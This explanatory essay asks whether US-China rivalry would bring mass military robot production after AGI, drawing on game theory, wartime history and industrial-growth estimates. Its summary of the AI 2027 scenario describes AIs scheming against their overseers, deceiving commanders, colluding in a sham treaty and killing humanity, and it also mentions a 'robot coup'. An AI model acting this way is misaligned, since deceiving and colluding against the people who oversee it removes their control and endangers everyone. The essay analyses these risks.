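# Would US–China rivalry lead to mass production of military robots after AGI?

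## What is the claim, and what must be true for it to hold?

Some forecasters expect the United States and China to order military robots in enormous numbers once AI can run research and factories. Each government would do so mainly because it feared the other was about to. AI-run industry would then build the robots, and the factories that make them, much faster than human-run industry builds weapons today.

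Nobody has observed a build-up of this kind. The case for expecting one draws on wartime history, rough models of machines that build machines, and written scenarios, and it helps to know which of these each number comes from.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, including design, planning and management, at least as well as they do it. The definition doesn't cover physical work, so a country could have AGI and still need people to weld, wire and carry. That is why so much of the argument is about factories. Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, however general its abilities. The two terms are easy to confuse, and Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* confused them in January 2026, when the Romanian broadcaster relayed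 a Guardian article on AI forecasts. AGI could exist for some time before the physical economy changes much, and the claim is about what Washington and Beijing would do in that period.

A military robot is any uncrewed machine for armed forces, new or refitted, on land, at sea or in the air, whether or not it carries weapons. A driverless supply truck counts. An autonomous weapon is a narrower category, a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. A missile-carrying drone flown by a remote pilot is a military robot but not an autonomous weapon. A government could therefore order a million robots and in principle keep people in charge of every shot, though finding an operator for each machine could be difficult.

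Misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. It need not malfunction or look hostile. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of the next few years, gives an example. A fictional company trains a model mostly to succeed at tasks and only a little to be honest, and the training process cannot distinguish honest answers from ones that only look honest. The resulting model has a strong drive to succeed and tends to treat the company's rules as an annoyance to work around.

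### Two routes to an automated military

Armed forces could automate a great deal without AGI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that Ukraine makes several million drones a year. He guessed that it made a few hundred a year at the start of the war, but was not sure. Without AGI, people still design and assemble the machines, and finance ministries decide how many to pay for. Output can still rise steeply, but hiring, tooling and budgets limit how fast, which gives a rival some time to notice and respond.

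The other route starts after AGI. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a research note from the think tank Forethought, describes how it might go. At first, AI directs human factory workers, watching through phones or cameras they wear, correcting them in real time and reorganising the plant around what it learns. This step needs no new robots, so it could come early. Demand for more physical labour then drives investment in better machines, which take over one task after another until people do only the jobs where they keep a strong advantage, and finally none. At that point the machines can collectively make more machines, with each factory making parts for the others, although no single robot copies itself. Davidson and Hadshar call the accelerating growth that follows an industrial explosion, and they expect rival states to compete for the military technology it would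 make possible. They also call their work rough and write that people could choose to stop at any phase.

The routes differ in how quickly a count becomes outdated. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively guess that the stock of robots might at first double in about a year. If so, a year-old intelligence estimate would be too low by a factor of two. It could also be wrong about the designs, because AI engineers would be revising the robots during production.

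The two routes can combine, since any production after AGI would start with the plants and suppliers that existed before it. They still need to be assessed separately, because a large drone order today is evidence that a government wants drones, but only weak evidence about whether AGI would lead to an order many times larger.

### The race ending of *AI 2027*

The most detailed version of the second route is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. It has two endings, and the robots multiply in the one called "race".

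The story follows an American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese competitor, DeepCent, which is about two months behind. OpenBrain announces AGI in July 2027. That autumn, its safety researchers find signs that the newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it, and the majority's main argument is that DeepCent is close behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of the company's. China's leader is losing the race and is frightened by evidence of misalignment, so he offers large concessions in return for a pause. The American president declines because his side is ahead.

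In 2028 Agent-5 persuades American commanders that China is using AI to build new drones, robots and hypersonic missiles and to prepare a nuclear first strike. It promises to match those weapons within a few months. In Beijing the Chinese AIs make the same argument about the Americans. The commanders agree to take humans out of the loop despite their discomfort, and both governments create special economic zones where AI plans production and ordinary regulation does not apply. Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost office jobs build the factories, and an AI shows them where each part goes through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity, and the rest makes consumer goods and weapons. By the end of 2028, seventeen months after the announcement of AGI, the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the two heavily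 armed governments agree to stop, but the deal is a sham that the AIs have arranged between themselves. In 2030 the AIs' joint successor kills almost everyone.

The million robots a month in the *AI 2027* scenario include robots of every kind, and the scenario gives no separate count of weapons. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo says he would expect such an economy's first products to include factory robots, autonomous vehicles, and mining and construction machines. To estimate the pace, the team looked at how fast the American economy turned to war production in the Second World War, then guessed that superintelligent managers (AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) might do it about five times faster. They extrapolated the factor of five from how far the best human industrialists outpace ordinary ones. Twelve million machines a year is only a few times Ukraine's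 present output of drones, but these would be different kinds of machines, and they could build the next factory.

In the story, the fear comes from warnings by two AIs that have already agreed to support each other against the humans. I think a robot build-up is worth taking seriously even if that conspiracy seems far-fetched, because Kokotajlo's argument in the interview doesn't depend on it. He argues that if China builds a self-replicating robot force and the industry behind it, and the United States does not, the United States loses the wars that follow. He adds that profit would encourage a build-up even without a Chinese rival. In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the "slowdown", OpenBrain spends a few months of its lead on safety and gets AIs it can trust, but it still goes back to racing.

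### How the scenario has fared

When it was published, *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI, with somewhat later median estimates. *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on co-author Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, praises a 2021 forecast by fellow author Kokotajlo as a garbled but basically reasonable history of the next four years. That forecast concerned AI software and the companies selling it, as does almost everything in *AI 2027* that can be checked so far.

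In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on quantitative measures was at roughly 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. The best score on a standard coding benchmark in mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a prediction of 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly above the prediction, at about $20 billion against $18 billion. At 65% of the predicted pace, the jump from full automation of coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. AI Futures Project thought slightly later than that was more likely, because it expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

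They have since moved their forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that AI's contribution to AI research now looks five months ahead of the scenario. Their main evidence is a report by METR, an independent evaluator, which estimated that Anthropic is improving its AI about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect an AI that outperforms human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows the work. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is close to AGI, arrives before 2028.

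There are reasons to treat this as tentative. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of the superhuman researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Lifland's own median for that milestone was around 2030 before the METR report, and a forecast that moved three years because of one document could move back. More importantly for robots, the scenario is being graded on coding, research speed, revenue and computing power. Its special economic zones don't appear until 2028, so nobody can grade them yet. AI research could advance faster than the scenario predicts while the factories fall years behind it.

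### Five links

For the claim to hold, five things have to be true.

1. Output can grow fast: AI-directed industry multiplies machines within months or a few years.
2. Leaders notice a rival's industrial growth and fear it.
3. They order weapons early, while the growth is still under way.
4. Civilian industry can convert, so that existing factories and finished robots serve the armed forces.
5. Nothing restrains the two governments in time, whether a treaty, domestic law or a technical limit.

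Kokotajlo finds most of this chain likely. Davidson and Hadshar support the part about output, though they expect physical growth to start later and be slower than growth in AI. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, told 80,000 Hours that what he calls a "sudden robot coup" could happen in a world where America and China have rival robot armies.

The strongest doubts about output concern the AI itself. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles far shorter tasks in real work than *AI 2027* projected, and that the gap is widening. Malcolm Murray, a co-author of the International AI Safety Report, expects real-world inertia to delay any change to society as a whole, according to Antena 3. In the same article, the psychologist Gary Marcus dismisses the scenario as a work of fiction.

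Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, agreed that companies could physically convert car plants to make robots. But she pointed out that companies today forgo some physically possible ways of getting more computing power because they aren't worth the cost. Kokotajlo replied that leaders would come to see the matter as existential, if only because their own AIs would tell them so. In May 2025, US Vice President JD Vance seemed to allude to *AI 2027* when he discussed the AI arms race with China. This is a small sign that the subject can reach high office, but discussing an AI arms race is still some way from ordering robots.

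The claim assumes that governments would order weapons early, and this assumption gets less attention than it deserves. In *AI 2027* itself, most new industrial capacity is used to build more capacity. A government that followed the same reasoning might delay its weapons orders until it had a larger industrial base.

Kokotajlo hopes for an international agreement on restraint but does not expect one. Yet he recalls that in probably a majority of the war games his team ran, the players representing the United States, China and other countries wanted some sort of deal. They did not reach one because they worried that the other side would cheat in a hidden data centre.

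The claim requires five conditions to hold together, which makes it less likely than it seems when told as a story. If each had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the rest, all five would hold about one time in three. Those numbers are only an illustration, and the conditions are not independent, because fast growth gives leaders more to fear and frightened leaders waive the rules that slow conversion. The effect of a failure would also depend on which condition failed. If car plants proved hard to convert, governments could build new ones and the robots would come later. If leaders put factories before weapons, an industrial race would follow and arming would be postponed. An agreement that both sides could check might prevent the build-up altogether.

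## Why would one country's robot production push its rival to order weapons?

Two governments can arm against each other even when neither wants a war. The usual explanation is the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe, so both arm. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) compares states with householders, who can bar their windows or move to a quieter street without alarming their neighbors, whereas states have few precautions that harmless.

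One of Jervis's examples is the British navy before the First World War. Britain depended on foreign trade and needed a fleet strong enough to keep the sea lanes open, but such a fleet could also cut Germany off from its trade and colonies. When Germany built a powerful navy, the British objected that its only use was to attack them. Jervis thinks they were partly right but often overlooked how threatening their own fleet looked to Germany.

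A lesser-known case is closer to robots because it concerns railways. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author thought a British line would give Britain a defensive advantage, while a Russian line would give Russia an offensive one. If both countries built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off, but he favoured building because the worst outcome was for only Russia to build. Jervis points out that he never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build. An American or Chinese planner could reason in much the same way about automated factories.

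### Offence, defence and telling them apart

Jervis uses two variables to explain why the dilemma is worse in some periods than in others. The first is whether offence or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to hold one's own. The second is whether an observer can tell offensive weapons and policies from defensive ones.

The balance between offence and defence affects how much rivals spend in response to each other and whether there is an advantage in striking first. If a state can offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces with 50 cents of defence, an extra $10 billion on one side requires only $5 billion on the other, and the increases shrink with each round. If it takes two dollars to offset one, they grow with each round. Where there is an advantage in striking first, a crisis is dangerous even between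 states that would rather be left alone.

Jervis counts a weapon as purely defensive if, like a fortification, it can keep an enemy out of your territory but cannot enter his. A committee of military experts at an interwar disarmament conference proposed a similar test, based on whether an armament could move under its own power. Where such a test works, a peaceful state can limit itself to defensive weapons, and a government that buys other weapons gives its neighbours a warning.

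States are safest when defence has the advantage and observers can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If defence has the advantage but the weapons look alike, the security dilemma persists in a milder form, and Jervis thinks this describes most of history. If offence has the advantage but the weapons differ, aggression is possible, though other states get some warning. Jervis calls the remaining case, in which offence has the advantage and the weapons look alike, "doubly dangerous", because peaceful states then buy the same weapons as aggressors and have the same reasons to strike first.

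Nobody has fought a war between robot armies, so the evidence on whether military robots would favour attack or defence comes from drones, and it is mixed. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson 2026), an essay for Project Syndicate, describes a 20-mile-wide belt along the front in Ukraine where drones dominate and people often survive for only minutes. Ferguson credits Ukraine's drones with stopping a much larger Russian army. But Ukraine also uses drones to attack refineries and other targets up to 1,000 miles away. Ferguson writes that American weapons are often orders of magnitude more expensive than the systems they have to attack or defend against, which favours whoever attacks with cheap machines. Cheap interceptor drones could reverse that advantage. Ferguson is arguing for a large Western drone industry and takes some of his figures from Ukraine's own commanders, so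 he may overstate how well its defence is working.

Jervis counts oceans among the best aids to defence, and the Pacific protects both the US and Chinese homelands against invasion, including by robots. But Taiwan is only about a hundred miles from the Chinese coast, and the same robots could be used to invade the island or defend it.

Robots do badly on the second variable. A fixed gun turret, a moored mine or a short-range interceptor is recognisably defensive, but a driverless truck can supply an attacking or a defending army, and a long-range drone can hit an invasion fleet or a power station. A robot factory is even harder to classify, because it is not itself a weapon but could make machines for an invasion. Jervis notes that states are most alarmed by transport facilities with no commercial value, because only military plans would explain them. A robot factory nearly always has commercial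 value, so foreign analysts can learn little about a government's intentions by watching one being built, and a peaceful government cannot use it to prove that it is peaceful.

Jervis also took some comfort from the time it takes to develop and deploy offensive weapons, because it lets a cautious state wait and see. AI-run industry could shorten that time, though it is uncertain by how much.

Robots would belong in the milder case that fits most of history if defence turned out to be stronger, and in the doubly dangerous one if offence did. Leaders would have to act on a guess about which was stronger. Before 1914, Europe's leaders thought the attacker had a big advantage, when trenches and machine guns actually gave it to the defender.

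### Two payoff tables

Jervis analyses the choice between arming and restraint with two simple games. The tables below use invented payoffs to illustrate how much the outcome depends on which game the two governments are playing. Each government either restrains itself or arms. Higher numbers are better, and the American payoff comes first.

*Prisoner's dilemma*

| | China restrains | China arms |
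|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States arms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

*Stag hunt*

| | China restrains | China arms |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| **United States arms** | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by arming, whatever the other does. If China doesn't arm, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by arming and 3 by not arming. If China arms, the United States gets 2 by arming and 1 by not arming. China's payoffs are the same, so both countries arm and get 2, although both would get 3 if neither armed. Trust doesn't change this, because a government would arm even if it were certain that its rival would not.

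The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's hunters, who catch a stag if they all keep their posts but lose it if one runs after a rabbit. In this game, arming alone is worth only 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, and the right choice depends on what the other side is likely to do. If *p* is the probability that China restrains itself, restraint gives the United States an average of 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, while arming gives 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 0.5*p*. Restraint is better when *p* is above two-thirds. A government that thinks its rival will probably hold back, but puts the chance at only 60%, should still arm.

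The tables differ only in the value of arming alone, and the game changes when that value passes 3. A robot lead would be worth 4 if it let one country dictate terms to the other permanently. It would be worth 2.5 or less if the rival could catch up within a year, or if the robots were expensive to maintain and brought only gains that trade would have brought more cheaply. The value therefore depends largely on how big a production lead could become and how long it would last.

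The value of 1 that the tables assign to restraining alone also matters, because Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma most strongly. If restraining alone were worth 1.5 in the stag hunt, because the state could recover in time, restraint would be the better choice whenever the rival was more than 50% likely to reciprocate. If it were worth 0, the threshold would be 80%. Idle factories that could start making weapons quickly are one way to make restraint safer, but they would also worry the rival.

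Governments make these choices repeatedly, and Jervis argues that cooperation is easier when a prisoner's dilemma repeats indefinitely, especially if the parties proceed in small steps and can inspect each other. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, describes a case where repetition does not help. Two gunslingers would each rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The victim could not punish the betrayal because he would be dead. Repetition would therefore help Washington and Beijing only if a state that fell behind in robots would survive to respond.

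The other qualification is Fearon's doubt that two states in a true stag hunt would fail to cooperate, since they could simply tell each other that they meant to. With these payoffs, cooperation might be harder than that. A government that had secretly decided to arm would still want its rival to hold back, because it would get 2.5 if the rival did and 2 if the rival armed too. It would therefore give the same assurances as an honest government, so the assurances alone would prove little.

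A third possibility is that leaders become convinced that two rival robot forces would probably end in catastrophe, and so lower the payoff for both arming to 0. In the first table, the best reply to an armed rival would then be to back down and take 1. Jervis calls this game Chicken. Each side has a reason to avoid the worst outcome, but also a reason to order robots early and publicly, so that the other has to back down.

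### Why a promise would not be enough

China might sincerely intend its robots for civilian work and say so. But a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use that strength later (the commitment problem), because its leaders may change their minds and their successors are not bound by what they said.

Fearon uses the commitment problem to explain why states go to war even though fighting destroys things, so some peaceful division of whatever is in dispute should always leave both sides better off. He accepts that the security dilemma may well foster arms races, but says it does not by itself explain why states fight instead of bargaining. A rapid shift in power can explain it, because the weaker state will be able to demand more once it is strong, and nothing it offers today prevents that.

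Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out when this leads to war. Two states divide something worth 1 in every period. The rising state would win a war today with probability *p*, and next period with probability *p* + *r*. War destroys a share *c* of the value, and the winner takes the rest for good. If the declining state fights now, it can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) per period. If it waits, the rising state will demand as much as it could get by fighting, (*p* + *r*)(1 − *c*), and leave the remainder. Comparing the two, a declining state that cares enough about the future prefers war now when

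*r* × (1 − *c*) > *c*

The rise in the rival's chance of winning, multiplied by the share of the prize that survives a war, must exceed the share the war destroys.

As an invented example, suppose robot production would raise China's chance of winning a war from 40% to 70%, and war would destroy a fifth of the prize. If the United States fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the prize. If it waits, China will insist on 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and leave it 0.44. Fighting is better for the United States because waiting would raise China's expected share from war by 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, more than the 0.20 that war would destroy. Both sides would do better with a lasting deal that gave the United States between 0.48 and 0.68, since China would get only 0.32 from a war today. But China cannot make such a deal believable, because once it is stronger it can insist on 0.56. If war destroyed 30% of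 the prize instead, the United States would get 0.42 by fighting and 0.51 by waiting, so it would wait.

A shift in the balance is dangerous when it goes a long way before diplomats can agree on new terms, so its speed matters as much as its size. If the same 30-point rise came in six steps of 5 points, with time to renegotiate after each, the left side of the condition would be 0.04 at every step, far below 0.20.

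Powell's condition for war also shows why the declining state would order weapons. Say the United States could buy enough robots to hold China's future chance of winning at 50%. It would then keep 0.60 by waiting, instead of the 0.48 it could expect from fighting, so it would gain from buying the robots if they cost less than 0.12 per period. China's prospects would fall from 0.56 to 0.40, which would give it a reason to order weapons too. A government could also threaten to sabotage its rival's AI projects, but buying weapons is the more familiar response.

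Powell points out that the cost of sustaining that race can itself become a motive for war. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but that the cost of doing so indefinitely might drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post that applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, describes the commitment problem in its most extreme form. Normally, other countries can cut off trade or military cooperation to punish a state that breaks its word. The post puts the chance above 50% that a country which developed superintelligence alone would become too strong for anyone to punish, but it gives no model for the figure, which is best read as one person's guess. According to the post, rivals would worry about what the leading country might do with its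 AI. If that country could guarantee to share the proceeds and leave others alone, they would much prefer that to risking a nuclear war.

### The missile gap

The argument so far has assumed that each government knows how strong the other is, but in practice they have to estimate, and estimates can be wrong. Between 1957 and 1961, the United States armed against a Soviet missile force that mostly did not exist.

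The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik that October. In an August 1958 National Intelligence Estimate, US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union had the capability to field 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961, or 1962 at the latest. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged such fears by boasting that his factories turned out rockets like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960, and within months of taking office he asked Congress for more missile submarines and more capacity to build land-based missiles.

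By then American spy satellites had begun to photograph the Soviet Union. In September 1961 the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, and later accounts put the number of operational missiles at about four. The American programme continued, and by 1967 it had produced more than 1,000 land-based intercontinental missiles. The false estimate does not explain all of these missiles, because there were other motives for building them, including rivalry between the armed services.

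The 1958 analysts were estimating what Soviet industry could make, and the Soviet government chose not to make it. Analysts judging a rival's robot factories could make the same mistake, because satellites can show what the factories are able to build but not what the government plans to build. The forum post on superintelligence adds that military hardware and data centres are fairly easy to assess from outside, but the capabilities of the AI they run are not. A state may also want its rival to misjudge it. Fearon includes private information, together with the incentive to misrepresent it, among his explanations for war, and Khrushchev's boast is an example of such misrepresentation.

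Secrecy can also lead to the opposite mistake. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan and made no real concessions. Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were even, but Japan could not explain why without revealing its plan of attack. A country that hid its robot production might therefore face a rival that armed too little and bargained too hard.

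### Do nuclear weapons already protect both sides?

The United States and China can each destroy the other's cities, and a larger robot force does not obviously change that. Jervis argued that nuclear weapons have much the same effect as a strong defence, because each side can destroy an attacker even though it cannot block the attack. When he wrote, the United States spent less than 1% of its national product on deterring a direct attack. He found missile submarines especially reassuring, because one side's submarine-launched missiles do not threaten the other's, and each government can decide how many it needs without matching its rival. By this reasoning, China could let American robot production grow without ordering weapons in response.

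Powell's condition supports the objection as far as war is concerned. If a war would destroy half or more of what is at stake, no shift in the odds can justify attacking first. Even if the rival were about to go from certain defeat to certain victory, *r* would be 1 and the left side of the condition would not exceed the right.

The main reply is that AI could take the nuclear deterrent away. In Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines sensors that could find the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones that could sabotage nuclear forces, and factories that could make thousands of interceptors for every missile. He thinks a couple of years' lead in superintelligence would bring complete dominance. These are conjectures. His real-world example of missile defence is an Iranian attack on Israel with about 300 missiles, of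 which the defenders reportedly stopped 99%. That rate is a success against conventional warheads, but it would still let through about three missiles, which could destroy three cities if they carried nuclear warheads.

Still, nuclear weapons weaken the case for arming against a rising rival much less than the case for attacking it. A government would not wait to arm until it was sure that its deterrent would fail. Powell assumes that war is equally destructive now and later, but a successful disarming strike would make the later war less destructive. Suppose China's chance of winning rose from 40% to 90%, and that by then it could win with the loss of only a tenth of the prize. China could then expect 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the prize from war, which would leave the United States with 0.19. Fighting now, in a nuclear war that destroyed nine-tenths of everything, would give the United States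 only 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. It would therefore do worse by attacking first, but it would have strong reason to spend heavily to avoid ever reaching that position.

However, the rival might spend its money on something other than robots. Jervis argued that a state can neutralise an opponent's search for a first-strike capability by spending much less on protecting its own retaliatory force. More submarines and better-hidden launchers could be a cheaper response to a million robots than building another million.

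Missile interceptors would probably cause more alarm than robot tanks, because a state that can shield its cities can attack without fear of retaliation. For this reason, Jervis classes city defences as offensive in a nuclear contest. Drones that hunt submarines raise the same problem, since they threaten the submarines a rival would use to retaliate. Two governments could therefore frighten each other badly even if each meant only to defend itself.

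Nuclear deterrence is also weaker outside a country's own territory. Jervis expected violence below the nuclear threshold to remain a problem even if both superpowers had perfectly safe submarines. Taiwan is the obvious example, since a robot force could decide a war there that neither side was willing to make nuclear. Ferguson explicitly sets nuclear weapons aside when he lists drone-making capacity and AI among the things that will determine military power, which may be reasonable for this kind of war.

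### Could talk of a race create one?

Some of the fear might come from the warnings themselves. Jervis points out that in the stag hunt, a hunter who says he suspects the others makes them expect him to leave, so they become more likely to leave first. In the second table, a government that gives its rival a 70% chance of restraint expects a payoff of 2.4 from holding back and 2.35 from arming, so it holds back. If a few belligerent speeches lower that estimate to 60%, it expects 2.2 from holding back and 2.3 from arming, so it arms, even though neither side's factories have changed.

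Aschenbrenner's essays show how this could happen. He writes that the free world's survival is at stake and that the United States must win, but also that the Chinese Communist Party has yet to wake up to AGI. If he was right about Beijing in 2024, he was urging his country to race a competitor that had not properly started, and Chinese officials could read his essays too. Such language can also convince a leader that a lead of a few months would be decisive. The payoffs then change from those in the second table to those in the first, where reassurance no longer works.

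Officials often fail to see how they sound to other countries. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that any nation that felt threatened by the new NATO treaty should remember that the guilty flee when no man pursues. Jervis uses the exchange to show how a government sure of its good intentions takes the other side's objections as proof of guilt.

Keeping quiet can also be dangerous. Britain in the 1930s was so anxious not to provoke a needless conflict that it treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, and Jervis blames that policy for helping to destroy Europe. Restrained public language cannot help much if the other government is already arming, or if arming is advantageous whatever anyone says. It would help most when careless talk does the most harm, while both governments are still unsure about each other.

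### Leaders who do not believe in AGI until late

This assumes that leaders notice what is happening. A president who thinks AGI is just marketing hype will not order robots to counter it, and may regard a rival's automated factories as ordinary industrial policy. Aschenbrenner expects the automation of software engineering, soaring AI revenue and trillion-dollar computing clusters to eventually convince both governments. Kokotajlo expects leaders to learn it from their own AI systems. Either could happen after much of the industrial growth has already taken place.

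Leaders who were slow to believe what was happening would place their first orders later, but they might eventually react more violently. In the worked example, a rise of 30 points was tolerable in six small steps but dangerous all at once. Leaders who ignored the first five steps would experience the whole rise as a single shock, with little time to negotiate. If only one government believed early, it might build a lead unopposed, then face a rival frightened to discover how far behind it was.

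Governments also have reasons to buy military robots that have nothing to do with AGI. Ferguson's case for a huge American drone force rests mostly on the wars in Ukraine and Iran. A general who dismisses AGI could still accept that case and cite Chinese drone production as the reason to hurry. Orders placed for those reasons would probably be much smaller than the ones Kokotajlo has in mind, but they would still give each country a military robot industry for the other to worry about before AGI arrived.

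## How fast could output grow, and would weapons or factories come first?

A lead in robot production would frighten a rival most if the lead could grow large before the rival caught up. That depends on how quickly the machines that make robots can multiply, and today's production gives a baseline for estimating this.

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, along with 81,000 four-legged robots, 570,000 robotic arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, most of them vacuum cleaners. Output of humanoids has been doubling every six months, but it started from almost nothing, and most buyers want them for research or marketing. Output of robotic arms, a mature product, takes about eight years to double.

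Sudden demand can make output grow faster. American production of fighter planes grew by a quarter a year before the country mobilised for the Second World War, and nearly tripled each year afterwards. The war in Ukraine had a smaller effect on first-person-view drones, raising growth in world production from 11% to 32% a year. Denain and Rivière apply similar speed-ups to robots and estimate that output would double every 10 to 16 months for drones and robotic arms, and every 5 to 8 months for four-legged robots. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

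Those projections assume that people still run the factories, and they exclude robots that build robots. So output could double about once a year without AGI, at least for one product over a few years. AGI might let output keep doubling across all of industry, where a shortage of workers would otherwise limit growth.

### From AI managers to automated factories

Davidson and Hadshar expect physical production to grow more slowly than AI itself, for two reasons. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as it has trained one, but manufacturing millions of humanoid robots would take years even with a perfect design. Robot technology also improves more slowly. They guess that it doubles in efficiency every one to four years, while AI algorithms do so in a year or less.

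One estimate of the output gain in the first stage, when AI directs human workers, multiplies three rough factors: 2 for bringing ordinary workers closer to the best, 3 for running every firm as well as the top firms, and 2 for office workers moving into manual jobs. The product is 12, rounded to about 10.

A tenfold gain looks optimistic. Some of the productivity gap between firms comes from better equipment, which advice can't provide, as Davidson and Hadshar partly acknowledge. Making ten times as many finished goods would also take far more steel, parts and electricity, so suppliers would have to improve just as much at the same time. And the gain would happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. It could still come quickly, since Davidson and Hadshar estimate in a forum summary of their work that it would happen within a few years. A tenfold rise over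 three years is a doubling every 11 months, about the pace they expect later from automated factories.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how fast such factories could first double the stock of robots. One compares the value factories add each year with the capital they use. American manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all of that output could become new capital, the amount of capital would double in about two years. They shorten this to a year or less because they expect superhuman management to raise productivity two to four times.

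The other estimate is based on how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, at twice the average pace, would do $240,000 worth of the same work. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes the manufacturer can spread the cost of its factory over many years. Doubling the robot population in five months would require building new factories in weeks, at enormous expense. Allowing for this lengthens the estimate to between one and two years, and replacing the engineers and managers with cheap AI shortens it to about one year. Davidson and Hadshar trust this method less than the comparison of output with cost.

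The paper's main text puts the initial doubling time on the order of a year, but the appendix with the calculation gives "a few years". The world's stock of robots last doubled in six years, so either figure would be a big acceleration.

Growth should then accelerate, because products usually get cheaper to make as manufacturers make more of them. If the cost of building a robot halves, the same factories can build twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar think the cost would halve after between one and five doublings of the robot stock, and after about three if robots improve like the economy as a whole. If it takes three doublings and the first takes 12 months, the next two would take about 9.5 and 7.6 months. The doubling time would fall to six months after roughly two and a half years, and to three months a little over a year later. This schedule rests on a guess,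 because Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy data on how fast robots get cheaper. The one estimate they list comes from an investment firm that did not provide its raw data.

The last stage involves very small machines, which could copy themselves faster because they take less time to build. Fruit flies, which have brains and limbs, can double their numbers in days, while rats need about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that robot doublings could eventually take only days or weeks. Living things show that physics permits such speeds, but nobody has designed a machine that could double that fast and also make tanks or chips. This stage would come too late to influence a government's first orders.

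### Other estimates

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar figure with more detailed data. He uses the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and separate tables of the equipment and buildings each industry holds.

Suppose an economy has a single industry, in which a dollar's worth of machines produces 90 cents' worth of new machines a year while 10 cents' worth wears out. The stock of machines then grows at a rate of 0.8 a year and doubles in about ten months. In an economy with hundreds of industries, all of them have to expand together so that steelmakers don't run short of electricity or machine shops of steel. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow when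 it reinvests everything.

Binder finds that a fully automated economy using American production methods from 2017 could double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If people consumed half the output, the economy would double every 20 months. Today's economy grows far more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of its output, uses most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment, and has no workers to staff extra factories.

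A longer technical account, *AI Industrial Takeoff Part 1*, tests how sensitive the result is to its assumptions. With factories running at emergency hours, the growth rate is 0.788 a year, a doubling time of about ten and a half months. With factories running their current hours, and robots and computing both ten times as expensive as expected, doubling takes just over two years. Lower-grade metal ores reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02. In the comments, readers disputed whether advanced computer chips would be the real bottleneck, which the author had not yet examined in detail.

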